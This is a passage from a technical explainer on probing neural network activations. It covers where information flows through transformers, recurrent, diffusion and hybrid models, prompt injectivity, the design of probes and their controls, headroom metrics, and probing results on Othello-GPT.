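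An encoder–decoder model such as T5 is easier to cut. Its encoder processes the source text before the decoder writes anything, and the decoder receives information about the source only through the encoder's final outputs. Together, the outputs at all source positions form a cut for that information.

### Between one token and the next

A cut can also run through the grid from top to bottom, between one generated token and the next. When Othello-GPT has processed 30 moves and picks a 31st, its next computation starts from the new move and the key-value cache of all eight layers. The cache holds 512 numbers for the keys and 512 for the values at each position and layer, or $8 \times 30 \times 1{,}024 = 245{,}760$ numbers in total, sixteen times as many as the row at a single layer.

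This cut leaves out much of what the network computed. The last layer forms its keys and values before it adds anything to the stream, so whatever it then computes at column 30 can influence later moves only through the choice of move 31. The scores for the moves the model didn't choose are lost. A state that a probe reads at the top of a column may therefore be gone one step later, unless the model computes it again.

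Some recent designs pass more than the cache from one token to the next. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), each position attends to the cache and also reads the previous position's layer outputs, so a cut between tokens must include both.

In a recurrent model, the past can affect later outputs only through the recurrent state, which Li and colleagues regard as a natural choice of $Z$. If the model has several layers, $Z$ must include the recurrent state of every layer. The third layer's state, for example, summarises the second layer's past outputs and may preserve information that the first two layers have since overwritten. In an LSTM, $Z$ includes two vectors per layer. Many newer recurrent layers also apply a short convolution to the last few tokens, so $Z$ must include the stored copies of those tokens too.

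The inputs still to come also belong in the cut. Suppose a Mamba model has read the sentence about Ana moving the key, and no reader can recover the key's location from any layer's state. The model can no longer use that sentence to predict where the key is. But if the story continues "Ben remembers that she put it in the drawer", the model can predict the rest correctly from the new words. So when a fact is missing from the states, the model has not retained it from the past, but it may still answer correctly later.

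Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer, so the cut must include both kinds of storage. One of the largest is Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent form of attention, and the other 24 attend to the full text so far. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the recurrent layers as keeping a single matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, where an ordinary attention head would store something for each token. After a million tokens, the matrix still has 16,384 entries, while each of the 24 other layers has a cache covering a million positions. A probe on the matrices could fail simply because the fact is stored in a cache.

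In November Moonshot released a successor, K3.1 Pro, in which those 24 layers no longer attend to every token position. A learned indexer picks up to 2,048 positions for each query. Raschka notes that earlier tokens remain available for selection at the next step, so a position the model ignores while processing one word can supply a fact it needs for the next. The cut therefore still has to include every earlier position.

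### Diffusion models and U-Nets

A diffusion model produces an image or a sound in many steps, starting from noise. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AG-REPA*, study a closely related kind of generator for speech and other sounds, a flow-matching model, in which the sample $z_t$ follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = v_\theta(z_t, t \mid X).$$

The network $v_\theta$ takes the current sample, the time and the conditioning $X$, which represents the requested speech or sound, and outputs the direction in which the sample should move. The sampler takes a small step in that direction and runs the network again. The cut between steps therefore consists of the noisy sample, the time and the conditioning. None of the network's internal activations survive, so anything it has worked out about the scene must either leave a mark on the sample or be worked out afresh. (Samplers that reuse directions from previous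 steps must carry those along too.)

The conditioning $X$ also matters within a step. Layer $l$ of this model computes $z_l = z_{l-1} + f_l(z_{l-1}, t, X)$, so every layer receives $X$ directly, and even the complete stream at one layer isn't a cut. If the request is for a dog that barks twice and a probe can't find the number of barks in $z_{12}$, layer 13 can still get the number from the request.

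Many image generators use a U-Net, a network whose first half repeatedly shrinks the picture into a coarser grid with more channels and whose second half enlarges it again. Long skip connections carry the activations from each resolution in the first half directly to the matching resolution in the second, so the small grid in the middle is not a true bottleneck. In a U-Net with grids of 64×64, 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 cells, and 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels respectively, the 8×8 grid has 32,768 numbers. The three skip connections around it carry 458,752 more, so the middle grid holds one fifteenth of the numbers in the cut. If a probe cannot find an object's exact outline in that grid, the most likely explanation is that a skip connection carries the outline.

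Diffusion can also generate text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts as all mask tokens. At each step the model processes the whole block and replaces the mask with the highest-confidence prediction, until no masks remain. Positions within a block attend to one another in both directions, and to earlier blocks through a key-value cache.

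Between two steps on the same block, the model carries forward only the cache and the partly filled block. A block of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,281 can hold at most about 1,060 bits, far less than the activations the model discards at every step. If the model works out in one step where the story's key is, and the word it fills in doesn't reveal the location, it has to work it out again in the next step.

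### Layers that read many earlier layers

The rule of taking activations after a skip connection's addition relies on later layers receiving only the sum. Suppose one layer adds 3 to some coordinate of the stream and the next layer adds −3. The sum is the same as if both had added nothing, so later layers in a standard transformer receive the same input in either case. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this as a practical limitation because layer 30 cannot access what layer 3 produced unless it is still present after all the additions in between.

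Several designs remove the limitation, but each makes the cut larger. The oldest that Heddes and colleagues describe is DenseNet, an image network in which every layer receives the outputs of all preceding layers side by side. Their DeepCrossAttention is a transformer whose queries, keys and values are each a separate weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on the input. A cut at layer 20 must therefore contain the model's input and the outputs of all the first 20 layers, at every position.

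They did this because they thought plain sums dilute useful information. In the test with rank-3 layers, a network with ordinary skip connections couldn't fully reproduce its input after 100,000 training examples, while one with learned weights on the earlier outputs reached a very small error after 1,000. They also found that trained models gave most weight to the input and the last few layers, so they made a more efficient version that keeps at most four vectors per position. These vectors form the cut: the model's input, the outputs of the last two layers, and the sum of everything between.

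Attention residuals, a 2026 design from the Kimi team, apply the same idea with attention over depth. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets it out, the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the token's starting vector, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and add up to one. Each layer has a learned query, which it compares with the earlier outputs to obtain the weights, so they differ from token to token. In the example with 3 and −3, a later layer could put nearly all its weight on one of the two outputs and recover what the sum had cancelled.

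*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that the full version must keep the output of every layer, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. In a model with 28 transformer blocks, the last of these layers can draw on 56 vectors at each position, compared with one in a standard transformer. Developers therefore tend to use a version that stores one sum for each group of layers. A layer then reads the starting vector, the sums of the completed groups and the running sum of its own group. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies a model of 0.6 billion parameters with 28 layers in eight groups, in which a layer reads between two and eight vectors.

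Some large models now use these designs. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro use attention residuals, as does the 80-billion-parameter model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), where each group spans four transformer blocks. In its announcement of K3, Kimi (2026) describes the change as replacing uniform accumulation across depth with selective retrieval. According to Raschka, it adds about 4% to training cost and 2% to inference cost, for a small but consistent improvement. A probing method that treats "the residual stream at layer 40" as a complete summary will carry over to such models only if it also collects the stored group sums. If it takes just the running sum, it examines only part of the cut, so failing to decode something is weak evidence that the information is absent.

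Hyper-connections instead run several residual streams in parallel, mix them with learned weights before each layer, and let every layer write to all of them. The cut at a given depth is the full set of streams. DeepSeek V4 uses a version of this, and so does GLM-5.3-Flash, which has four streams.

*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) tests which streams matter by setting two of them to zero at one layer and measuring how far the model's predictions move. It then restores one stream and measures how much of that change is reversed. If restoring either stream reverses nearly all of it, the two hold copies of the same information, and a probe would succeed on both. If both are necessary, a probe on one could fail even though the model represents the fact. The experiment freezes the mixing weights at their normal values, so it measures what the streams contain but not how removing them would affect the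 mixing.

### Bottlenecks built into a model

A designer can build a narrow cut into a model instead of looking for one in a finished model. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes a residual bottleneck model that does this for a purpose unrelated to interpretability, which is to train one model across computers connected by ordinary internet links. Different layers run on different machines, so training is practical only if little data has to pass between them.

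At each boundary between machines, a small encoder compresses the output of the last feed-forward layer from $H$ numbers per position to $h$. A direct path keeps the first $h$ coordinates of the stream and drops the rest. The model adds the two and sends only the sum across the boundary. The sum is therefore a cut, but the encoder's output alone is not, because the direct path goes around it. In the main experiments $H$ is 4,096, so compression by a factor of 100 leaves about 41 numbers at each position.

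The narrowing increases the model's loss. In models of 2 and 3.5 billion parameters divided among eight or more machines, the loss stayed about 0.24 to 0.30 nats above that of an uncompressed model, making perplexity 27% to 35% higher. Such a model has at least seven of these boundaries, so these figures don't show how much a single narrow cut would raise the loss. A researcher could search this cut thoroughly, but its 41 numbers have no assigned meaning, so she would still have to find out what they represent.

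A concept bottleneck model first uses the input to predict a list of human-labelled concepts, whose meanings are assigned in advance, and then computes its output from that list. If the input affects the output only through the list, the list is a cut that people can read directly. But no list of labelled concepts covers everything a language model needs to predict text.

Steerling-8B is a large-scale attempt to deal with this. Between the transformer and the final conversion into scores for each token, Madsen and colleagues insert a module that rewrites the hidden state $h$ at each position as

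$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 labelled concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for about three times as many unlabelled concepts that the model learns during training, and $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$ is the remainder. Since the last step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of a part from each concept and a part from $\varepsilon$.

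Because $\varepsilon$ is defined so that $\bar h$ equals $h$, the module removes no information. The concepts alone are not a cut, because information can bypass them through $\varepsilon$. Training pushes $\varepsilon$ to be small, partly by randomly switching it off. After the model's second stage of training, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the scores.

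Dropping $\varepsilon$ would force everything through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training models of about a billion parameters from scratch, with and without the term. The version without it had a higher loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version that kept the term. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the term eliminated roughly half of the advantage over guessing. They kept $\varepsilon$ in the 8-billion-parameter model, but did not test how the gap between the two versions changes with model size.

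The result is some evidence that a complete readable cut reduces performance, but it concerns one design. The smaller model had no $\varepsilon$ and used a compressed set of vectors for the unlabelled concepts, and it might have done better with a richer set. Even with a richer set, the cut would have been only partly readable, since most of its concepts have no human label. Labels can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" whose activation also encodes gender, which a person reading only the label would miss.

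The module also sits at the end of the network. For one prediction, $\bar h$ at that position is a cut, and the concepts plus $\varepsilon$ describe it completely. It is not a cut for a longer text, because when Steerling-8B starts a new block, it attends to the keys and values stored for earlier blocks by the transformer layers, which come before the module. A fact about the story can therefore pass from one block to the next through the cache without appearing among the concepts.

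## What a probe's score shows about the information present

When a probe fails, the fact may be missing from the activations, or it may be there in a form the probe can't read. For transformers, a theorem makes the second explanation much more likely. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for almost all parameter settings of a GPT-type transformer, two different prompts never produce the same final state at the last token position. That state therefore identifies the whole prompt, and with it every fact that the prompt determines. This is true even of an untrained network with random initial weights.

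### Why two prompts almost never collide

In the lamp network, a single press produces the same hidden units whether it came at the first chance or the second. This collision occurs only because all three bits have a weight of exactly 1. With weights of 1, 1.01 and 0.98, the eight possible records would produce eight different values of $h_1$: 0, 0.98, 1, 1.01, 1.98, 1.99, 2.01 and 2.99. Weights drawn at random have no chance of producing an exact tie.

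The proof extends this idea to transformers. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final state at the last position for prompt $s$ and parameters $\theta$. For two different prompts, define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. Each part of the network is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point, and so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.

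One parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, the starting vectors alone can separate them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy that token's information forward. Starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of causing a collision. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all pairs at once.

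The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. A gradient descent step, $\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, is also real-analytic here. Outside a set of measure zero, it can stretch and bend a small region of parameter space but can't flatten it.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to individual layers. At each layer, either some pair of prompts shares the same vector under every parameter setting, or almost no setting gives any two prompts the same vector. Before the first layer, the vector at the last position depends only on the last token, so prompts with the same last token always share a vector. After attention, a single head can give those prompts different vectors.

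After Othello-GPT has read 30 moves, its hidden state at the last position in layer 4 is almost certainly different for every game, so the board can in principle be determined from it. But the traces of some moves may be too faint for later layers to use, and layer 5 may still bring in a much clearer version of that information from another position.

### The limits of finite precision

The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited precision. Von Strauss notes that the guarantee for training doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, and that ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't strictly satisfy its assumptions.

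Some different prompts must produce the same last-position state in Llama-3.1-8B, because there are more possible prompts than possible states. The state has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so the possible prompts outnumber the possible states once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times that long.

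Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from text and computer code, and found no collisions in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also took ten prompts with very similar states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision caused no collisions either.

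Rounding the activations is riskier. Von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits. Suppose the closest two states are a distance $m$ apart, each has $d$ numbers, and a computer rounds every number to the nearest multiple of $\delta$. Each number moves by at most $\delta/2$, so each state moves by at most $\sqrt d\,\delta/2$. Two states can't meet if both move less than half the distance between them, so rounding is safe whenever

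$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt d}.$$

For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the prompts in that sample, this allows steps of just under 0.01.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt, but it needs the states at every position of a layer. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model reproduces the observed state at that position. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average.

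Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the same model and recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts. The higher figure came from a longer search that checked more candidates. The mistakes were mostly on common function words. Both methods need to recover only one token from each state, given all the earlier tokens. Recovering a whole prompt from the last state alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for it to future work.

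They conclude that probes don't fail because the information is missing. This seems right for prompts of ordinary length. But it also means that we learn almost nothing about a transformer by finding that a fact is "present", since every fact the prompt determines is present in trained and untrained networks alike. Networks can differ in how simple a probe can be and still recover the fact.

### Should a probe be simple or strong?

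In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. If $T$ is the target, $Z$ the activations and $q$ the probe's predicted probabilities, then

$$I(T;Z) \ge \mathcal{H}(T) - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(T\mid Z)],$$

where $\mathcal{H}(T)$ is the uncertainty about the target before anyone looks at the activations. A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true mutual information. If the aim is to measure that quantity, deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse.

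People who prefer simple probes usually want to measure how accessible the information is, rather than how much is present. The injectivity theorem strengthens their case. For a fact that the prompt determines, a perfect probe would measure the same mutual information at every layer where the theorem applies, so its score couldn't show what the network had worked out. Garg (2026) recounts in *How High Is 0.6?* that Pimentel and colleagues had themselves noted that, by the data-processing inequality, no representation can contain more information about a fact than the input does.

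Simple probes have a drawback too, because a network may encode a property in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. Neither simple nor complex probes are right for every purpose, so researchers need to state which kinds of probe they allowed when they report a score.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made the allowed readers part of the definition in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. For a class of readers $\mathcal{V}$, the usable information is

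$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid Z).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid Z)$ is the lowest average log-loss (the negative log of the probability given to the correct answer) that any reader in the class can achieve from $Z$. The other term is the lowest average log-loss that any reader in the same class can achieve without using $Z$.

In the lamp example, if all eight records are equally likely, the input bits and the hidden units each carry exactly one bit of information about whether the lamp is on. A linear classifier can extract none of it from the input bits, since its best strategy is to predict even odds every time, but it can extract all of it from the hidden units. The network has made this information usable by a linear classifier without adding any information about the lamp.

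Garg shows that $R^2$ also fits this framework. If readers predict a numerical target $T$ with Gaussian errors of a suitable fixed size, the usable information is $\mathrm{Var}(T)\,R^2$. The $R^2$ of a linear probe is therefore the usable information for linear readers divided by the target's variance.

Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures what activations add to a baseline $B$, such as the model's starting word vectors:

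$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to T\mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid B,Z).$$

The researcher trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the activations together. This avoids penalising a layer for discarding information that the baseline still holds. With this method, Hewitt and colleagues found that deeper layers added more information beyond the word vectors than separate probes had suggested.

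Description length also takes into account how many examples a probe needs. In the version by Voita and Titov (2020), we imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. The first $t_1$ labels, each with $K$ possible values, cost $t_1\log_2 K$ bits. We then train a probe on those labels, use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

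$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 q_i\big(\text{labels } t_i+1 \text{ to } t_{i+1}\mid\text{activations}\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels and $S$ is the number of blocks. Two probes may end up equally accurate, but the one that learns the pattern after 100 examples gives a shorter code than the one that needs 10,000.

### Untrained networks and random labels

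The most direct way to find out what training contributed is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Zhang and Bowman did this in 2018 for networks that process sentences and found that probes on untrained recurrent layers identified parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on trained ones. The probes on trained layers did clearly better only when they had fewer training examples, the kind of difference that description length captures.

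Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a test of the probe itself. They started with a real task, labelling every word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them. They define a probe's selectivity as

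$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was much better at memorising but hardly any better at grammar. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did little to raise selectivity on this task.

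Hewitt and Liang also compared layers with an untrained network. Its recurrent layers had random weights, but they ran on ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Larger probe: accuracy | Larger probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
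| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems barely better than random weights. Hewitt and Liang attribute its higher selectivity to individual words being harder to identify in that layer, so a probe there can't rely as much on memorising which words are usually nouns.

Testing probes on random labels has a weakness, because a probe's score depends on how easily it can identify words from the activations as well as on its own capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

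High selectivity does not show that a layer has learned to compute a property. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 even on layers with random weights, which passed along information already in the trained word vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which overstates the evidence if "encodes" means that the layer has learned to compute it.

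Control tasks are more useful when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 main comparisons, so they must detect something besides position.

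For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times, divides the probe's error by the average error on the shuffled data, and subtracts the result from one. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than on the shuffled data, and a score of 1 means it makes no error.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A probe can beat both kinds of control and still reveal little about the network. The target may follow easily from a simple part of the input, as when the last word of Ana's story names the container. The input may also contain too little information to predict the target well, and then a low score would not show a fault in the network.

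Garg's method deals with both problems by placing a score between two reference points. Let $O$ be a simple part of the input, chosen beforehand, and let $I$ be the full input. The floor and the ceiling are the best possible $R^2$ from each:

$$\rho_O^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The headroom is the difference, $\Delta = \rho_I^2-\rho_O^2$. If a probe on the activations scores $R_H^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

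$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2-\rho_O^2}{\Delta}.$$

A probe can score below the floor, which makes $U_H$ negative. A score at or below the floor is no evidence that the activations contain information about the target beyond $O$.

Garg's main test uses meta-analysis, the practice of combining results from several studies. Study $i$ reports an effect $x_i$ and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which is larger when the study has fewer participants or noisier measurements. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that no study reports. The best weight for each study is

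$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2+\tau^2}.$$

Garg trained small transformers to predict the overall effect from 32 studies. The networks received each study's effect and sampling variance but not $\tau^2$. To weight the studies well, they had to infer $\tau^2$ from the spread of the reported effects.

The probe's target is $T=\log\sum_i w_i$, the logarithm of the total weight. Here $O$ contains only the sampling variances, and $I$ adds the reported effects. Scoring above the floor therefore requires some information about $\tau^2$ from the effects. Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance, rather than differences between studies, accounted for most of the noise. Because the process that generates the data is known, it was possible to calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. For the largest network, the results were:

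| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Even a perfect reader of the full input could score only 0.47 on the shifted data, and the network's activations yielded about the same share of what was available as before. The lower raw score therefore does not by itself show that the network's representation broke down, although its prediction error also rose twelvefold. Similarly, the score of a probe for $\tau^2$ itself fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while the share recovered went from 0.84 to 0.85.

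Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here. With linear readers, the gain from adding the activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the headroom for linear readers fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share of headroom recovered stayed at 0.95.

Garg proves that headroom can disappear in two ways. Suppose the target depends on $O$ and a hidden quantity $Z$, which is $\tau^2$ in this case. One possibility is that $Z$ stops mattering to the target. If changing $Z$ by one unit changes $T$ by at most $L(O)$, then

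$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

For two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.2, raising $\tau^2$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the total weight from 15 to about 3.1. With variances of 5 and 10, the same change only cuts it from 0.30 to 0.28. When the sampling variances are this large, they almost determine the total weight, and the floor rises towards the ceiling.

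The other possibility is that the rest of the input, $X$, stops revealing $Z$. If varying $Z$ can change $T$ by at most $M$ in total, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{M^2\,I(X;Z\mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)},$$

with the mutual information in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Noisy effects make it hard to tell real differences between studies from chance, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. This accounts for most of the change in Garg's experiment. Of the total loss of headroom, just over four fifths came from the falling ceiling.

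The method also helps compare datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how deeply each cell was sequenced. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Predictions from sequencing depth alone scored 0.60 and 0.13. With those scores as floors, the probe's shares of the headroom were much closer, at 57% and 52%.

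Even if a probe recovers a large share of the headroom, the network may not have done the inference. Garg's probes included neural networks and boosted decision trees, which could do some of the inference themselves. This seems to have mattered little in the meta-analysis, since a linear probe scored 0.60 on the original data and 0.40 on the shifted data. For text prompts, the injectivity theorem implies that a probe of unlimited complexity could recover all the headroom even from an untrained transformer. Measuring headroom therefore doesn't remove the need to limit the probe's complexity and compare against an untrained network.

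The share recovered is also a poor guide to how well the network uses the information. On the original data, the network's error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$. On the shifted data, it was about twice as large. Some of that gap was unavoidable because the network is never given $\tau^2$, but some may come from later computation that no longer suits the data.

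The result also depends on the choice of $O$, so Garg recommends choosing it before seeing the scores and, where no single choice is natural, reporting results for several increasingly informative versions. Underestimating either the floor or the ceiling inflates the share recovered, and when the two are close, a tiny difference in score can change the share greatly. Garg also applied the method to published probes for Othello boards, geography, truth and user demographics, with mixed results.

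### Predicting the activations instead

A higher probe score for one property than for another doesn't show that the activations mainly represent the first property. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) report two probes on the speech model wav2vec2, one that identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and one that identified the speech sound with 70.3% accuracy. They explain that the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, and that neither score measures how much of the activations the property accounts for.

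Their encoding probe reverses the direction of prediction. It uses a linear regression to predict the activations from a list of known features, such as the speaker, the speech sound and acoustic measurements. The part it can't explain is

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\mathrm{res}}}{SS_{\mathrm{tot}}} = 1-R^2,$$

where $SS_{\mathrm{res}}$ is the sum of squared errors and $SS_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the total variation in the activations. Shen and colleagues then remove one group of features, fit the regression again and measure how much the unexplained part grows. The increase shows what that group contributes beyond all the others.

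In the original wav2vec2, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to the encoding probe's prediction of the network's activations, even though speaker identity was easier to decode. This mismatch between decoding and contribution was larger in a version trained further to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from that version's top layers, but removing them from the encoding probe's inputs made almost no difference to its predictions, while removing speaker identity left nearly all the variation in the activations unexplained.

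The method can also separate properties that tend to occur together. Words and grammar are closely related, so a probe that seems to detect grammar may be recognising words instead. In BERT, a language model, removing grammatical features from the regression's inputs made its predictions of the activations worse, even though the inputs still included a vector for each word. The activations therefore contained some grammatical information that those word vectors didn't account for.

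These contributions depend on which features the researcher includes and in how much detail each is described, and a linear regression can miss nonlinear relationships. A property can be important even if its contribution is small. In the lamp network, with all eight records equally likely, whether the lamp is on explains only about 2% of the variance in the hidden units. Yet a linear probe reads the lamp's state from them perfectly, and a later layer could do the same with a single weighted sum.

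## Probing experiments with Othello and chess models

Othello and chess have no chance or hidden information, so the list of moves completely determines the position, and a probe could in principle reach 100% accuracy. A network trained only on move lists is never given the board, so it must compute any board representation in its activations from the moves. Most of this research uses Othello, whose rules are simpler than those of chess.

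### Othello and the network trained on it

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. Every trapped disc changes colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

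Black can open with C5 (letters stand for rows), for example, which traps White's disc on D5 and turns it black. If White answers with C6, it traps D5 diagonally and turns it white again. If White plays E6 instead, D5 stays black. D5 never appears in the move list, and its colour depends on how the other moves combine, so no weighted sum of the moves gives the colours on the board. Occupancy is much easier to work out, because a square that appears in the list holds a disc for the rest of the game.

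Li and colleagues trained the eight-layer Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The token vectors started out random, so the network began with no information that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

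These figures describe the network's first choice after a legal game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, and 885 of them were legal throughout. The network rarely breaks the rules on any one move, but the small chance of an error accumulates over nearly 60 moves.

### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to label it black, white or empty from the activations at the last position in the move sequence. They tried linear probes and nonlinear probes with one hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of squares each type got wrong, for the network trained on synthetic games and for an untrained copy.

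| Layer | Linear probe, untrained | Linear probe, trained | Nonlinear probe, untrained | Nonlinear probe, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

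Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 53% of squares. A probe that could tell which squares were occupied, but guessed each disc's colour at random, would be wrong for half as many, about 26.5%. Both probes on the untrained network have roughly this error rate. The linear probe on the trained network does only slightly better, and its error never falls below 20%.

The nonlinear probe's error, by contrast, falls to 1.7% at layer 7. The same kind of probe stays near 26% on the untrained network, so it can't be working out the flips by itself. The untrained network's activations almost certainly identify the whole game too, but in a form that this probe can't use. The trained network must therefore do most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the board. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

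### "Mine" and "yours"

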